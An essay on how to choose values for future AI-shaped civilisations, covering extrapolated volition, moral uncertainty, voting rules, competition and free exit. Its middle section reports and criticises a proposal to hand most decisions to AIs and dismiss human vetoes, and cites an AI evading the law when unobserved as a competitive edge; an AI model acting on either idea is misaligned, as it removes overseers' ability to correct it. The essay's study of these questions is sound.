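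Some idealizations are still less arbitrary than others. Many different procedures might produce the same verdicts, or at least many of the same ones. The philosopher doubted that many of his possible idealized selves would want to eat as many bricks as possible, and none that he found remotely plausible wanted to torture cats. Founders could rely on verdicts like these even if the procedures differed on everything else.

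A reader objected to the idea that people should always bet on such agreement. The idea is that they gain if reflection converges and lose nothing if it doesn't, since no answer would then be better than another. The reader thought this suited people whose values are still unformed, but that someone with firm convictions may give up a cause she thinks worth fighting for in exchange for the result of a procedure she hardly understands.

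The philosopher ends up treating idealized selves as advisers rather than authorities. He trusts an imaginary ghost of himself that can visit any place and time but is not much cleverer than he is. As the ghosts in his example build civilizations and grow stranger, he trusts them less, and eventually he must decide whether to keep deferring to them. He thus accepts the circularity argument's point that somebody must choose at some stage. But the choice comes after much good advice, so it can still be better than the one the founders would make today.

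### Coherent extrapolated volition

Indirect normativity is Nick Bostrom's term for giving an AI a way to work out the right values instead of giving it the values themselves. The best-known proposal of this kind, Yudkowsky's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004), is older than the term. It suggested that a superintelligent AI should start from what humanity would want if people "knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were", and had grown up farther together.

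In his simplest example, Fred asks for box A because he wants a diamond and thinks it is there. The diamond is in box B, so in one sense Fred wants box B. An AI would extend this reasoning to moral questions and to everybody alive, and would act where the results agreed. It would have to track how unpredictable a person's extrapolated wishes are ("spread"), how far they contradict one another ("muddle"), and how hard they would be to explain to the person as she is now ("distance"). With enough distance, Fred might find his extrapolated self as baffling as Joe found galaxy Joe.

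Yudkowsky chose the method partly by imagining that his enemies were building the AI. He asked what advice he would give to terrorists who were sincerely afraid of making a moral mistake. Telling them to adopt his values would be useless, because they would refuse. He could advise them to consider what they would think if they knew more, and to include the whole world in the calculation. He thought they might give him the same advice. This is a good reason to prefer a method that does not specify anyone's favoured conclusion, but it is not evidence that the method leads to the right one.

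He acknowledged that "the decision to hand decisions to humanity is still a decision." He also saw that the definition could not use "wiser" without explaining it. Using an invented word, he wrote, "You cannot ask what definition of flongy you would choose if you were flongier." His solution was to start with simpler improvements. The AI would ask what people would mean by wisdom if they knew more and thought faster, extrapolate them toward that kind of wisdom, and then ask again.

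This avoids the immediate circle, but the starting point still matters. A later account, Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, concedes that even "know more" and "extrapolate a human" seem complicated and value-laden. Yudkowsky accepted that different reasonable starting definitions might lead to different final ones, each the best by its own standard. He was content with any of them as long as people ended up somewhere nice to live, but people who disagree about values will also disagree about what counts as nice.

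Programmers could take advantage of this by trying several definitions and keeping the one whose result they liked. Suppose each reasonable definition is equally likely to favour lineage A, B, C or D. Programmers who accept the first result have a 25 percent chance of getting their favourite. With three tries the chance is 58 percent, and with sixteen it is 99 percent. Yudkowsky described searching for a result one likes as gerrymandering. He would permit about three tries if the earlier ones failed, but was very reluctant to permit sixteen.

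Arbital argues that people can agree on a method of this kind while expecting different results. Two scientists who disagree about the mass of the electron can agree to let an AI settle the matter by ordinary scientific reasoning, each expecting to be proved right. The agreement is easier to reach before the AI has answered. But the electron has a mass whatever the scientists think, so the example shows that a method can resolve a dispute when there is a fact to discover. It is less reassuring to people who suspect that their values will still differ after they know all the facts.

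### Whose volition counts

The proposal extrapolates every living human, including young children and members of tribes that have never heard of AI. It leaves out other animals and the dead. Arbital's reason for omitting animals is that if people ought to give them a say, people's extrapolated selves will realize this and do it, whereas including animals from the start could make a mistake permanent.

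But Arbital points out that the people who build the AI could use the same reasoning to extrapolate only themselves, because their extrapolated selves will include everybody else if that is right. So the case for including all living humans, and only them, rests partly on politics. Living people can protest or withdraw their support, and "everyone alive" is a simple boundary that they might agree on without much bargaining.

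One commenter on the page listed several rival proposals for whom to include and how to weight them. A rich person might propose weighting people by their present influence, someone old-fashioned might include everybody who has ever lived, and a parent of many children might include future generations. The commenter also doubted that equal weights were the natural way to prevent conflict, because equal weights would reduce the influence of almost every researcher, investor and regulator whose cooperation the project needed.

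Another proposal was to extrapolate only Nobel Prize winners, excluding peace prize winners, in the hope that they would be kinder than humanity as a whole and agree more with each other. Critics replied that the prize selects mainly for intellect, which extrapolation is supposed to provide anyway, and that a small group of similar people with large egos might all go wrong together. It is easy to verify that someone has won a Nobel Prize, but there is little reason to think that winners have better values.

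A large electorate has its own dangers. Yudkowsky thought there was a real possibility that 80 percent of extrapolated humanity would turn out selfish and outvote the other 20 percent. He still refused to write a list of rights into the AI's starting instructions, because he expected at least three of any ten he wrote to be wrong. He preferred to give someone else a final veto.

The rule for combining people's wishes matters here too. In an addition from 2023, Arbital credits Thomas Cederborg with noticing a flaw in one version of bargaining, in which a randomly chosen person becomes dictator if the talks fail. Suppose 1 percent of people want to create a hell for everybody else, which would be 100 times as bad as a heaven would be good. For the other 99 percent, failed talks are then worth

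0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × (−100) = −0.01.

This is slightly worse than nothing, so they would do better to let the 1 percent take the whole future, as long as nobody created the hell. Everyone in this example has an equal chance of becoming dictator and may be perfectly informed, so listing the judges' good qualities would not have revealed the problem.

### Real people reflecting

Toby Ord and William MacAskill have both supported the long reflection, which would begin once humanity was safe from extinction. Real people would do the reflecting that an extrapolation only simulates. Nobody would have to trust a vast, unfamiliar mind, because each generation could understand and argue with the one before it.

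Small steps can still add up to a large change. The participants would also need to set rules about who may speak, which kinds of persuasion to forbid, whether people may alter their own minds, and when to stop. A society that banned the egoist's novel might reach a different conclusion from one that put it in every school.

A diversity hedge could make the long reflection more informative. If lineages A to D reflected separately for fifty years under different rules and reached the same view, the founders would have some reason to think the rules had made little difference. They would need to rule out a shared origin as the explanation, since all four might have learned their first values from the same human books. If the four disagreed, the founders would learn that at least some of the results depended on where the reflection began or how it went, but they would not learn which lineage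 had gone wrong.

### Handing decisions to AIs that philosophize

In *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs*, a guest post for the research organization Forethought, Bentham's Bulldog (2026) proposed letting AIs make most important decisions once people had good reason to trust them. These AIs would take moral arguments seriously and sometimes change their priorities as a result. They would follow any objective moral truths they found. If there were none, they would look for a compromise among the views people would hold after ideal reflection, weighting each view by its support.

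The post says people should first look for AIs that are not secretly scheming, have stable preferences, are willing to revise their values, and have done well with less important decisions, such as running a company. The AIs should also be good at philosophy. Professional philosophers could judge whether the AIs were better at it than the best humans, and researchers could design benchmarks.

Like Kivy, the author hopes to recognize a good judge without knowing her verdicts. This is possible for some philosophical skills. An AI that finds hidden assumptions in other people's arguments, and in its own, has shown a useful skill whatever it concludes. But on the questions that matter most, philosophers have no agreed answers to check its conclusions against.

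Bentham's Bulldog gives the example of two views about population. Totalism adds up everybody's well-being. Critical-level theories count an extra life as good only if its well-being is above some threshold. Suppose the threshold is 2 and a lineage creates a million people with a well-being of 1 each. This is a gain of one million under totalism and a loss of one million under the critical-level theory. Two AIs could do equally well on every test of reasoning and still disagree about whether to create these people.

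One of the post's requirements, that AIs sometimes hold moral views people do not hold, also favours some conclusions in advance. A careful AI that concluded common opinion was right would fail it. Past societies were so often wrong about slavery or torture that it would be surprising if present morality needed no correction, but that expectation is already a moral judgement.

An AI might mistake its own preferences for objective truth. Bentham's Bulldog replies that people can ask the AI about this once they have some assurance that it is good at philosophy. That would be reasonable if the assurance came from tests on questions like the one they were asking. If it came from other questions, they would be relying on the AI's judgment to check that same judgment.

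The post compares a human veto over wise AIs to letting a beginner overrule Magnus Carlsen's chess moves. The comparison is apt if the AI does know better. But a beginner who cannot follow Carlsen's reasons can still count how often he wins, because the rules of chess define a win. Nobody can count how often an AI is right about morality without a standard for what is right.

Bentham's Bulldog might reply that the judge does not have to be very reliable, because so much is at stake. In the post, Bentham's Bulldog guesses that a compromise between reasonable moral views would have less than 10 percent of the value of the best future, and that a future not guided by moral values would have less than 10 percent of the value of the compromise. An unguided future would then have less than 1 percent of the value of the best one. If a failed handoff is worth nothing, even a chance of success slightly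 above 1 percent would justify trying.

But a failed handoff could be much worse than nothing. If it were as bad as the best future is good, the chance of success would have to exceed about 50.5 percent to justify the handoff. The argument therefore depends heavily on how much harm a wrong judge would do, so the post calls for strong evidence that the AIs are safe before anyone gives them control.

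Bentham's Bulldog also quotes with approval a statement by Anthropic about the values it hopes its Claude models will have. Anthropic wants Claude to follow a true, universal ethics if there is one. If there isn't, it wants Claude to follow the consensus that would emerge if humanity's moral traditions developed in ways their followers endorsed. If there is no such consensus either, it wants Claude to follow the ideals in the statement itself, refined by processes that people committed to those ideals would accept. This is a sensible hedge between metaethical views, but it leaves open how to recognize a true ethics and which kinds of development or refinement count as improvements.

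### What people would accept

Shortly before the release of ChatGPT, researchers surveyed 1,000 people in the United States about how to choose instructions for powerful AI. They described a personal assistant, a government adviser and a robot worker. For each, participants rated five sources of instructions: the company that made the AI, a wide range of people's preferences, the values of its users, what the users would do if they had a very long time to think, and the AI's own view of which action would have the best outcome for society. Participants answered questions about how developers should design the AI and how far they themselves would trust it.

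Letting the company decide did very badly, while letting users decide did well until the AI was advising a government. The reflective options generally did better than the others. Asking the AI to consider many possible outcomes and choose the best one for society did best overall.

The survey is some evidence that ordinary people might accept a judge who reflects, at least when the alternative is a company. Acceptance matters because a judge whom nobody accepts may never get to decide. But the researchers told participants that the AI was smarter than people and very good at carrying out the intent of its instructions, so the survey did not measure whether people would trust a judge whose competence was in doubt.

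It also leaves r unchanged, because people can like a method that gives wrong answers. The most popular instruction asked for the best outcome without defining "best", so people with opposite values could all support it. The researchers described a similar case, in which believers from rival denominations would happily let God settle their moral disputes because each side expects God to agree with it.

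## Hedging over judges, and rules that choose themselves

Founders who cannot tell which judge is sound could treat judges as they treated lineages, and keep several. Suppose they have two candidates and know that exactly one is sound, but have no idea which. As before, the sound judge picks the good lineage with probability 0.8 and the unsound one with probability 0.1. The founders can choose one of them at random to award the whole world, or let each judge award half of it:

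| How value depends on the good lineage's share | One judge awards everything | Each judge awards half |
|---|---|---|
| Value equals the share | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| Value equals the square root of the share | 0.45 | 0.60 |

The extra judge makes no difference on average in the upper row but helps a good deal in the lower row, where the result is better than the 0.5 that permanent quarter shares would give. Nobody has to find out which judge is sound to get this improvement. The 0.60 assumes that the judges make their mistakes independently.

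But the founders have now adopted a rule for combining judges, and a supporter of one judge may think she should award three quarters of the world instead of half. If the founders are unsure about the shares too, they could keep several rules for dividing the world among judges, but they would then need a rule for combining those rules. This is Agrippa's regress again, and philosophers who study moral uncertainty have argued at length about their own version of it.

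### Solomon and the book of advice

*What to Do When You Don't Know What to Do…* (Sepielli, 2014) begins with Solomon, who has to decide whether to jail a murderer named Norman. Jailing him would achieve none of the forward-looking aims of punishment. Solomon thinks Norman probably deserves prison anyway, though this would be a weak reason to send him there. If Solomon jails him and is wrong about what he deserves, he will have locked a person in a cage for no good reason.

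Suppose there is a 0.6 probability that jail is better than freedom by 1 unit, and a 0.4 probability that it is worse by 10. Solomon reads in a book on moral uncertainty that he should take the stakes into account. On average, jail is worse by 3.4 units, so by this advice he should free Norman. Solomon thinks the advice is crazy. He decides that it is rational to do whatever is most probably right, so he jails Norman.

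The book's author could say that Solomon acted irrationally, since her theory implies it. Sepielli did not find this entirely convincing, because he thinks rationality should be sensitive to a person's own perspective, and Solomon had considered her theory and rejected it. She could offer Solomon another rule for people who are unsure about the rule in her book, but Solomon might doubt that one too.

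In *Should You Look Before You Leap?*, Sepielli separated two difficulties. An adviser who offers a rule, and then a higher rule for people who doubt the first, may end up giving contradictory advice. And people who are uncertain at every level seem to have nothing to guide them, so whatever they do is a leap of faith.

He noticed that life rarely feels like this. He would not bet his life on what the strings of a guitar are, but he can play a chord without thinking about it, and he needs a rule only when he feels lost. This explains how people manage to act, but it does not make their actions any less risky. He gave the example of a doctor who is unsure whether a medicine is safe for a child. If she drinks some coffee, feels a rush of confidence and writes the prescription, the child is no safer than if she had written it while still in doubt.

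Sepielli still thought it better to leap late than early. A leap need not be blind, because the doctor who is unsure about the medicine is quite sure that she should not prescribe turpentine. Somebody who combines several plausible rules also gives each of them some weight, instead of giving it all to one. By this reasoning, founders who split the world between two judges are still leaping, but less recklessly than if they backed a single judge. The argument is about how the options look to people who already find both judges plausible, so it gives them no assurance that either judge is sound.

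### A rule that applies to people who reject it

Tarsney, in *Metanormative Regress*, used the regress to argue that some rule must bind people whether or not they accept it. Without such a rule, a person who doubted one rule would need a higher one for acting on that doubt. But a sensible person has at least a slight doubt, at every level, about whether the rules permit what she is about to do. She would never reach a rule that applied to her, so she could never choose rationally. Tarsney considered this unacceptable, at least for an imaginary person who can reason for as long as she likes without giving anything up.

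He also gave an argument that does not involve a regress. If rules of rationality applied only to people who believed them, nobody could be wrong about what was rational, and it would be hard to say what beliefs about rationality were about. Similarly, if a judge's verdicts were right simply because she believed them, she would have no reason to look at the lineages' records.

The binding rule could be the true moral theory itself, and some philosophers accept this. Solomon would then have to do whatever was right, however little he knew about it. Tarsney's main objection uses an example from Podgorski. A safe option is worth 0, and a risky option leads to outcome t or outcome u with equal probability. According to theory T, t is worth 1 and u is worth −2, while theory U reverses these values. The risky option is therefore worth −0.5 on average by either theory, so a person bound by the true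 theory would have to refuse it. But that person might know that t will happen if T is true and u will happen if U is true. The risky option is then certain to be worth 1 by the true theory, and refusing it is certain to be a mistake.

So Tarsney put the binding rule one level higher. It tells people to respond appropriately to their own beliefs about what they have reason to do. In his illustrative version, they multiply each option's value under each moral view by that view's probability, add up the results for each option and choose the one with the highest total. Solomon should therefore free Norman, whatever he thinks of the book.

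A critic of the diversity hedge will notice that Tarsney stops the regress by exempting one rule from it. He acknowledges this as a drawback he must accept to avoid the regress. But the rule does not mention any lineage, so founders who follow it still have to learn about A, B, C and D before they know what to do.

They also need to know how much is at stake according to each judge. Suppose the founders think that Judge 1 has a 0.6 probability of having the right values and Judge 2 a 0.4 probability. The judges score two of the lineages as follows:

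| | Judge 1 | Judge 2 | Weighted total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, original scores | 10 | 0 | 6 |
| B, original scores | 0 | 30 | 12 |
| A, each judge rescaled from 0 to 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.6 |
| B, each judge rescaled from 0 to 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.4 |

B wins on the original scores, but A wins after rescaling. The rescaling follows a proposal by Ted Lockhart, who wanted to treat moral theories equally by giving them all the same maximum and minimum scores in each decision. Sepielli, in *Decision-Making under Moral Uncertainty*, objected that what people ought to do would then depend partly on the method of comparison they picked, which seems irrelevant. He also thought the idea of being fair to a theory made no sense. If the judges are people, one can be fair or unfair to them, but treating them fairly is no evidence that equally much is at stake on their rival views.

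Tarsney responded by assuming that all moral views already use one scale, and by treating doubts about how they compare as further moral uncertainty. The founders can then do the calculation, but they must still decide how likely it is that Judge 2's 30 means three times as much as Judge 1's 10.

Designers of AI systems face a similar regress. Robinson (2025), in *The AI-design regress*, argued that the existing ways of stopping it are either too arbitrary or too difficult to implement. *A Regress Argument Concerning Autonomous Self-Correction in AI Agents* describes an AI agent that repairs its own failures. The agent has to assess how well it is doing, but the assessment can fail too, and so can any check on the assessment. Feedback from the environment is one possible way to end the regress. For example, if an AI system wrongly concludes that it has fixed an irrigation pump, the field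 will stay dry. A judge who gives everything to the wrong lineage may never get such clear evidence of the mistake.

### When two judges settle on an answer

The regress would do less harm if people disagreed less at each level. Suppose Judge 1 gives lineages A and B weights of 0.9 and 0.1, while Judge 2 gives them 0.2 and 0.8. Judge 1 puts 0.7 of her trust in her own opinion and 0.3 in Judge 2's, while Judge 2 puts 0.6 in her own and 0.4 in Judge 1's. Each judge then replaces her weights with an average of both judges' weights, counting each in proportion to her trust, and they repeat this many times.

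| Round | Judge 1's weight for A | Judge 2's weight for A | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.900 | 0.200 | 0.700 |
| 1 | 0.690 | 0.480 | 0.210 |
| 2 | 0.627 | 0.564 | 0.063 |
| 3 | 0.608 | 0.589 | 0.019 |

Each round cuts the gap to 30 percent of its previous size, and both judges approach 0.6 for A and 0.4 for B. There is a quicker way to find this result. If w₁ and w₂ are the judges' final shares of influence, another round of averaging must leave them unchanged:

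w₁ = 0.7w₁ + 0.4w₂.

The shares also have to add up to 1, so w₁ is 4/7 and w₂ is 3/7. A's final weight is 4/7 × 0.9 + 3/7 × 0.2 = 0.6. Judge 1 has more influence because Judge 2 trusts her more than she trusts Judge 2.

The founders did not have to decide how much influence each judge should have, because the judges' trust in each other determined it. Tarsney regards a 2021 result by Philip Trammell as the most promising attempt to escape the regress along these lines. On his account, the result applies to someone who takes only finitely many rules seriously at each level. Every rule must give each option a number on a shared scale. That number must fall strictly between the lowest and highest numbers given by the rules one level down, so if those range from 2 to 5, it must be above 2 and below 5. The range must then shrink to a single value, though without further assumptions this may happen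 only beyond every finite level. The two judges satisfy these conditions, and it also helps that they keep the same trust in every round.

Tarsney objects that ordinary views do not meet the conditions. Acting on whichever moral theory seems most probable is not a compromise, because it means following one theory and ignoring the rest. Solomon's rule of doing whatever is most probably right can take every theory into account, but it does not seem to give options values on a shared scale. Many moral theories do not assign numbers to options, or do not compare every pair of options. A person who could reason without limit might also take infinitely many rules seriously, with no upper limit on the values those rules assign.

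Judges can fail to meet the conditions too. If Judge 1 and Judge 2 each trust only themselves, averaging never moves their weights for A from 0.9 and 0.2, and the founders have to decide how much each judge counts. A gets a weight of 0.55 if the judges count equally and 0.725 if Judge 1 counts three times as much as Judge 2.

A stubborn judge is more dangerous when the other judges are willing to compromise. Suppose the judge loyal to A joins the original pair, gives A a weight of 1 and trusts no other judge. Judges 1 and 2 each transfer 1 percent of their trust to the newcomer and reduce the rest in proportion. After 100 rounds, they both give A a weight of about 0.85. If they continue indefinitely, A's weight approaches 1, because they keep moving towards the loyal judge's weights, which never change.

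The founders could keep such judges off the panel, but the result depends on whom they admit even when everyone is open-minded. Suppose they add a copy of Judge 2 with the same opinions, which would be easy if she were an AI system. Everyone trusts the copy as much as the original, and each judge scales down her trust in each judge so that the total is still 1. The three judges settle on about 0.45 for A, so B is ahead. If they had recognized the copy and split their trust in Judge 2 between her and the copy, A would have stayed at 0.6. Judges who learned from the same data might be partial copies of each other, which would be harder to notice.

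The averaging also adds no evidence about the lineages, because the judges' opening weights already include whatever they learned from fifty years of records. If both judges misread the records in the same way, they will end up agreeing on the mistake.

### Rules that would elect themselves

The founders could ask whether a rule for choosing lineages would also choose itself, rather than look for ever higher judges. Koray (2000) studied this property, which he called self-selectivity, in *Self-Selective Social Choice Functions Verify Arrow and Gibbard-Satterthwaite Theorems*. A group uses a rule to choose among some options, then uses the same rule to choose among several rules, including itself. If the rule picks a rival, it "rejects itself according to its own rationale", as a later paper, *Self-selective social choice functions*, puts it.

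The 25 voters from the earlier example elected A under plurality, B under the Borda count and C under pairwise comparison. If they know this in advance, those who like A best will vote for plurality, those who like B best for the Borda count, and those who like C best for pairwise comparison. Each voter will rank the three rules in the same order as the lineages they elect.

| Rules on the ballot | Winner under plurality | Winner under the Borda count | Winner under pairwise comparison |
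|---|---|---|---|
| All three | Plurality | Borda count | Pairwise comparison |
| Plurality and Borda count | Borda count | Borda count | Borda count |
| Plurality and pairwise comparison | Pairwise comparison | Pairwise comparison | Pairwise comparison |
| Borda count and pairwise comparison | Pairwise comparison | Pairwise comparison | Pairwise comparison |

When all three rules are on the ballot, each elects itself. The founders learn nothing from this about which rule to use, because all three pass the test even though each would give control of the world to a different lineage. Plurality elects itself against both rivals together but loses to either one alone, so the result also depends on which rivals are on the ballot.

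Pairwise comparison does best here, but it produces no winner when majorities of Condorcet's three voters prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, each by two votes to one. Suppose a tie-breaker makes A the winner. Two of the three voters prefer C to A, so in a vote between this rule and one that elects C, they will choose the other rule. If the tie-breaker had picked B or C, two voters would still have preferred another option. Any rule that decides between two options by majority will therefore reject itself in this case if the right rival is on the ballot.

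Koray proved a much more general result about rules that always pick a single winner from any finite number of options, when voters rank the options without ties. A rule is universally self-selective if, roughly, it chooses itself whatever the voters prefer and whichever rivals it faces. Koray showed that a rule that is neutral (the options' names make no difference) and unanimous (an option every voter ranks first wins) is universally self-selective if and only if it is dictatorial, meaning that one particular voter always gets her favourite. He also showed that, for these rules, universal self-selectivity is equivalent to independence of irrelevant alternatives together with strategy-proofness, which means that no voter can get a result she prefers by misreporting her ranking.

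A dictator's rule passes because, if Judge 1 always gets the lineage she likes best, no other rule can suit her better. She will vote to keep her own rule, and only her vote counts. The rule is also neutral between the lineages, because swapping A and B on her ballot swaps them in the result. But it fails anonymity, the equal treatment of voters. A rule can therefore always choose itself and be neutral between lineages while giving one person all the power.

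Later work narrowed the set of rules under consideration. Koray and Unel (2003), in *Characterization of self-selective social choice functions on the tops-only domain*, limited it to rules that use only voters' first choices. *Self-selective social choice functions* introduces a constitution that excludes inefficient rules, such as one that might elect C when everybody prefers B. Few people would object to excluding such a rule. But whether a rule chooses itself depends on which other rules are allowed, as it did for plurality, so whoever writes the constitution has some say in which rules choose themselves.

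### Rules that nobody can replace

The 25 voters knew which lineage each rule would elect. People who have to choose a rule without knowing this may instead care about its general properties, such as how many votes a change requires. Salvador Barberà and Matthew Jackson studied voting thresholds in this way. They called a threshold self-stable if no other threshold can win enough votes to replace it when the existing threshold decides the vote. This requirement is weaker than Koray's because it compares a threshold only with other thresholds, and only in one particular society.

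Suppose a council of nine judges can move resources from one lineage to another. Five judges think a transfer should need six votes, the other four think five votes are enough, and all of them prefer thresholds closer to their ideal. A threshold of five is not self-stable, because the five judges who want six have just enough votes to raise it. Six is self-stable, because only four judges want to change it, and they would need six votes. Seven, eight and nine are not self-stable, because all nine judges would rather have six.

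Suppose one judge comes to believe that nothing should happen without everyone's consent. Unanimity then becomes self-stable too, because abolishing it takes all nine votes and she will withhold hers, even if the other eight dislike the rule. A council that starts with unanimity is stuck with it, but the same nine people would settle on requiring six votes if they started by requiring five.

Barberà and Jackson also considered constitutions that have one threshold for ordinary decisions and another for changing that threshold. If the council needs five votes to move resources but six to change that rule, the five cautious judges can no longer raise the threshold. They could have replaced the rule if five votes were enough to change it, but it lasts because the founders made it harder to amend.

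If a rule chooses itself, or survives a vote held on its own terms, that shows only that the rule is stable. If A already holds most of the world when the council first meets, and the council starts with a unanimity rule, a single judge who favours A can block every transfer and every attempt to change the rule. The arrangement is stable, but supporters of B, C and D would have good reason to deny that it is neutral.

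## Selection without a judge: competition, free exit and division

Founders who distrust every judge could let the lineages compete, let people move freely between them, or give each lineage a permanent share of the world. Nobody would then have to rank A, B, C and D. But the founders would still have to write the rules, and a rule about who may fight or leave can favour some values just as a judge can.

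### Whatever spreads

Hendrycks bases his argument about competition among AIs on three conditions from the biologist Richard Lewontin. Natural selection operates when individuals differ (variation), later individuals resemble earlier ones (retention), and some kinds spread faster than others (differential fitness). None of these conditions requires genes, so they can apply to ideas, AI systems or web browsers. Internet Explorer, for example, died out as users left for better browsers, and Microsoft built its successor on the same technology as Chrome.

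A diversity hedge satisfies two of the conditions by design: the founders keep lineages with different values, and each lineage passes its values on. Hendrycks also cites a theorem by the statistician Ronald Fisher that a population adapts faster the more it varies. So if the lineages' shares depend on how well they compete, the variety the founders kept as insurance will speed up selection.

The Price equation, which Hendrycks mentions as the general mathematical description of this process, shows what selection responds to:

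Δz̄ = Cov(w, z)/w̄ + E(wΔz)/w̄.

Here z is any trait, w is the factor by which a lineage grows in a year, and bars mark averages across the lineages. The first term measures selection among lineages, and the second measures changes within them, such as drift. Suppose z is 1 for the good lineage and 0 for the other three, and each of the four starts with a quarter of the world. The good lineage grows by 2 percent a year because it spends some of its income on things that don't help it expand, while the others grow by 3 percent. If no lineage's values drift, the average of z changes by about −0.0018 in the first year, so the good lineage's share falls from 25 percent to 24.8. Its share is 17 percent after 50 years, 4.5 percent after 200, and about 0.25 percent after 500.

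This can happen without anyone disapproving of the good lineage. The result depends only on how the lineage's goodness correlates with growth. If good values helped a lineage grow, for instance by making it a more reliable trading partner, and the two growth rates were swapped, the good lineage would have 70 percent of the world after 200 years.

Hendrycks expects the connection to be a bad one. He argues that selection tends to favour selfishness, meaning behaviour that helps something spread at the expense of others, whether or not it intends any harm. Male lions often kill cubs fathered by other males, which makes the mothers ready to mate again sooner, so a gene for kindness to all cubs would not last long. Similarly, an AI instructed to avoid getting caught breaking the law has more options than one instructed never to break it, and will do better whenever it can break the law unnoticed.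 Even if some developers build altruistic AIs, others may build less altruistic ones that outcompete them.

But the looser instruction is an advantage only where enforcement is weak. Hendrycks acknowledges that unprecedented coordination could prevent competitive struggles and so thwart natural selection. Founders who choose competition therefore have to decide which tactics to forbid. Allowing war favours lineages that are good at fighting, forbidding war and letting each lineage's share depend on its sales favours those that make what buyers want, and leaving everything unregulated favours whoever is strongest at the start.

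### Can values and success come apart?

Some people expect competition to stop shaping values once AIs become sophisticated enough. Suppose C wants to fill the world with gardens, while D wants only to expand. C sees that planting gardens now would leave it with less land later, so it expands as fast as D and postpones the gardens until the race is over. An AI with almost any goal could use this strategy. AIs may also be better at it than people, because they don't die of old age and might be able to copy their goals exactly into their successors.

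The usual reply is that C has to make sure its successors still want gardens. It will be designing minds cleverer than itself, and checking their values slows its growth. If D is content with any successor that spreads, it can skip most of the checks and try bolder designs. The patient strategy therefore works less well the longer the competition lasts. Suppose checking reduces C's growth from 3 percent a year to 2.5 percent. After 20 years C is 91 percent as large as it would have been without the checks, but after 200 years it is only 38 percent as large, and after 1,000 years less than 1 percent.

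A single dominant power could end the race, but its departments may compete for influence and its distant colonies may break away, as many colonies have. The competitors could instead agree to stop, but somebody would need to enforce the agreement.

Continued competition would not necessarily be a disaster. It would hold back a fanatical lineage, because keeping its successors exactly like itself would put it at a serious disadvantage. Competition may also have several stable outcomes, because each lineage's environment consists largely of other lineages. A lineage may lose by breaking its promises if most others keep theirs and refuse to trade with cheats, but it may do better by cheating if everyone else does. Early choices could therefore matter for a very long time.

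Nobody has tested such a competition with real AI lineages, so the dispute remains open, but neither side gives the founders much reason to rely on competition to find the good lineage. If a lineage's success doesn't depend on its values, the result depends on which lineage started with the most resources. If it does, the winner will have whichever values spread best under the founders' rules.

### Nozick's framework for utopia

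Free exit leaves selection to the people who live with the lineages. The best-known version is Robert Nozick's, in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). He thought people differ too much for any one kind of community to be best for everyone, so he proposed a framework in which people can found communities of any kind, try them out, and leave the ones they dislike. A community may be much stricter than the framework, as long as its members can leave.

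He introduced the idea with a thought experiment in which you can create any world you like and live in it, but everyone you put there can leave for a world they create themselves. A world is stable if none of its inhabitants can imagine another lasting world in which they would rather live. For example, you could not keep servants who would prefer to live elsewhere.

Nozick contrasted two ways of finding a good society. A design device produces one from a description, so the designer has to know in advance what the society should be like. A filter device starts with many candidates and removes the failures. Nozick favoured filters because people are complicated and nobody knows enough to design the best society for them. The founders had a similar reason for keeping four lineages.

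Suppose lineages C and D each begin with half the population, and resources move with people. If 3 percent of C's residents move to D each year and 6 percent of D's move to C, C ends up with two thirds of the population. Each resident has decided only where to live, so nobody has compared the lineages as wholes.

Nozick recognized that a filter still has a standard, since its results depend on the candidates it starts with and the qualities it removes. Free exit removes whatever residents dislike enough to leave. That probably includes much cruelty, but it might also include demanding schools or high taxes that pay for the care of strangers.

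The question of who can leave is harder to settle in the real world than in the thought experiment. Moving is expensive, and a community may hide the alternatives from its members. Nozick worried particularly about children, who would need some way to learn what else exists. A person brought up by D may never want to leave. A digital mind running on D's computers can leave only if another lineage offers it hardware and D hands over the program. If D keeps a copy, it is unclear whether the mind has left.

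Someone willing to leave also needs somewhere to go. In Nozick's model, an association has no reason to admit anyone who would take more from it than she contributes. The people who most need to escape a bad lineage may therefore have the fewest offers.

The framework also has to specify who counts. If resources follow residents, copying causes the same problem as in a vote, because D can manufacture digital residents instead of attracting them. Animals can't apply to move, and future people can't choose where they are born.

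None of this works without an enforcer. If D stops its people from leaving while C allows exit and continues to lose 3 percent of its people a year, C will lose 78 percent of them in fifty years, even though D is the less popular place to live. Nozick gave a central authority the job of stopping communities from invading one another and protecting each person's right to leave. Such an authority has to decide whether a large debt or a drug that makes people want to stay violates that right, though it doesn't have to decide which lineage is best.

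Like Patten's version of neutrality, the right to leave favors some views over others, because Nozick's framework cannot accommodate people who want to force everyone into their own ideal community.

### Dividing the world for good

Founders could also give each lineage a permanent share of resources and never pick a winner. In the four-lineage example, backing A yields 0.4, while equal shares yield 0.5 if value grows with the square root of resources and 0.25 if value is linear. Fixed shares also remove the third of Lewontin's conditions, at least among the lineages, because no lineage can increase its share by spreading faster.

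Some philosophers have suggested that individuals should handle moral uncertainty in a similar way. The Happier Lives Institute's *The property rights approach to moral uncertainty* describes a donor torn between a theory that favours global health and one that favours the future. Under one plausible proposal, she would give 60 percent of her earnings to global health charities. *Wheeling and dealing* (Plant, 2022) explored a version in which each theory has an imaginary agent, who receives resources in proportion to the person's confidence in the theory and can bargain with the other agents.

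Trade could make equal shares much more valuable to the founders than 0.25. Suppose almost all resources are in distant galaxies, and some of the lineages care only about what happens near Earth. They would happily sell their distant galaxies to the good lineage for a little more land nearby. If the good lineage has to share the distant galaxies equally with any others that want them, it gets:

| Other lineages that want distant galaxies | Good lineage's share of them |
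|---|---|
| None | 1 |
| One | 0.50 |
| Two | 0.33 |
| Three | 0.25 |

So even if value is linear in resources, an equal division gives more than the 0.4 from backing A, as long as at most one of the other three competes for the galaxies. Nobody has to recognize the good lineage, because it gets the resources through its own willingness to give something up for them.

### Ten thousand to a million powerholders

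The example is a small version of a model that Forethought's *The value of moral diversity* credits to William MacAskill. Forethought asks how many people with different values should hold power after a rapid advance in AI. In the model, "bodhisattvas" want to use as much of the universe as possible in the way that is actually best. "Rivals" want the same resources for something incompatible, such as keeping space pristine or filling it with copies of themselves. "Easygoers", who are much more common, would be satisfied with a utopia in the Milky Way and care little about the rest.

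After an auction of space, the easygoers own the Milky Way and nearby galaxies, and the bodhisattvas and rivals divide everything else. If there are B bodhisattvas and R rivals with equal resources on average, the future achieves a fraction

B/(R + B)

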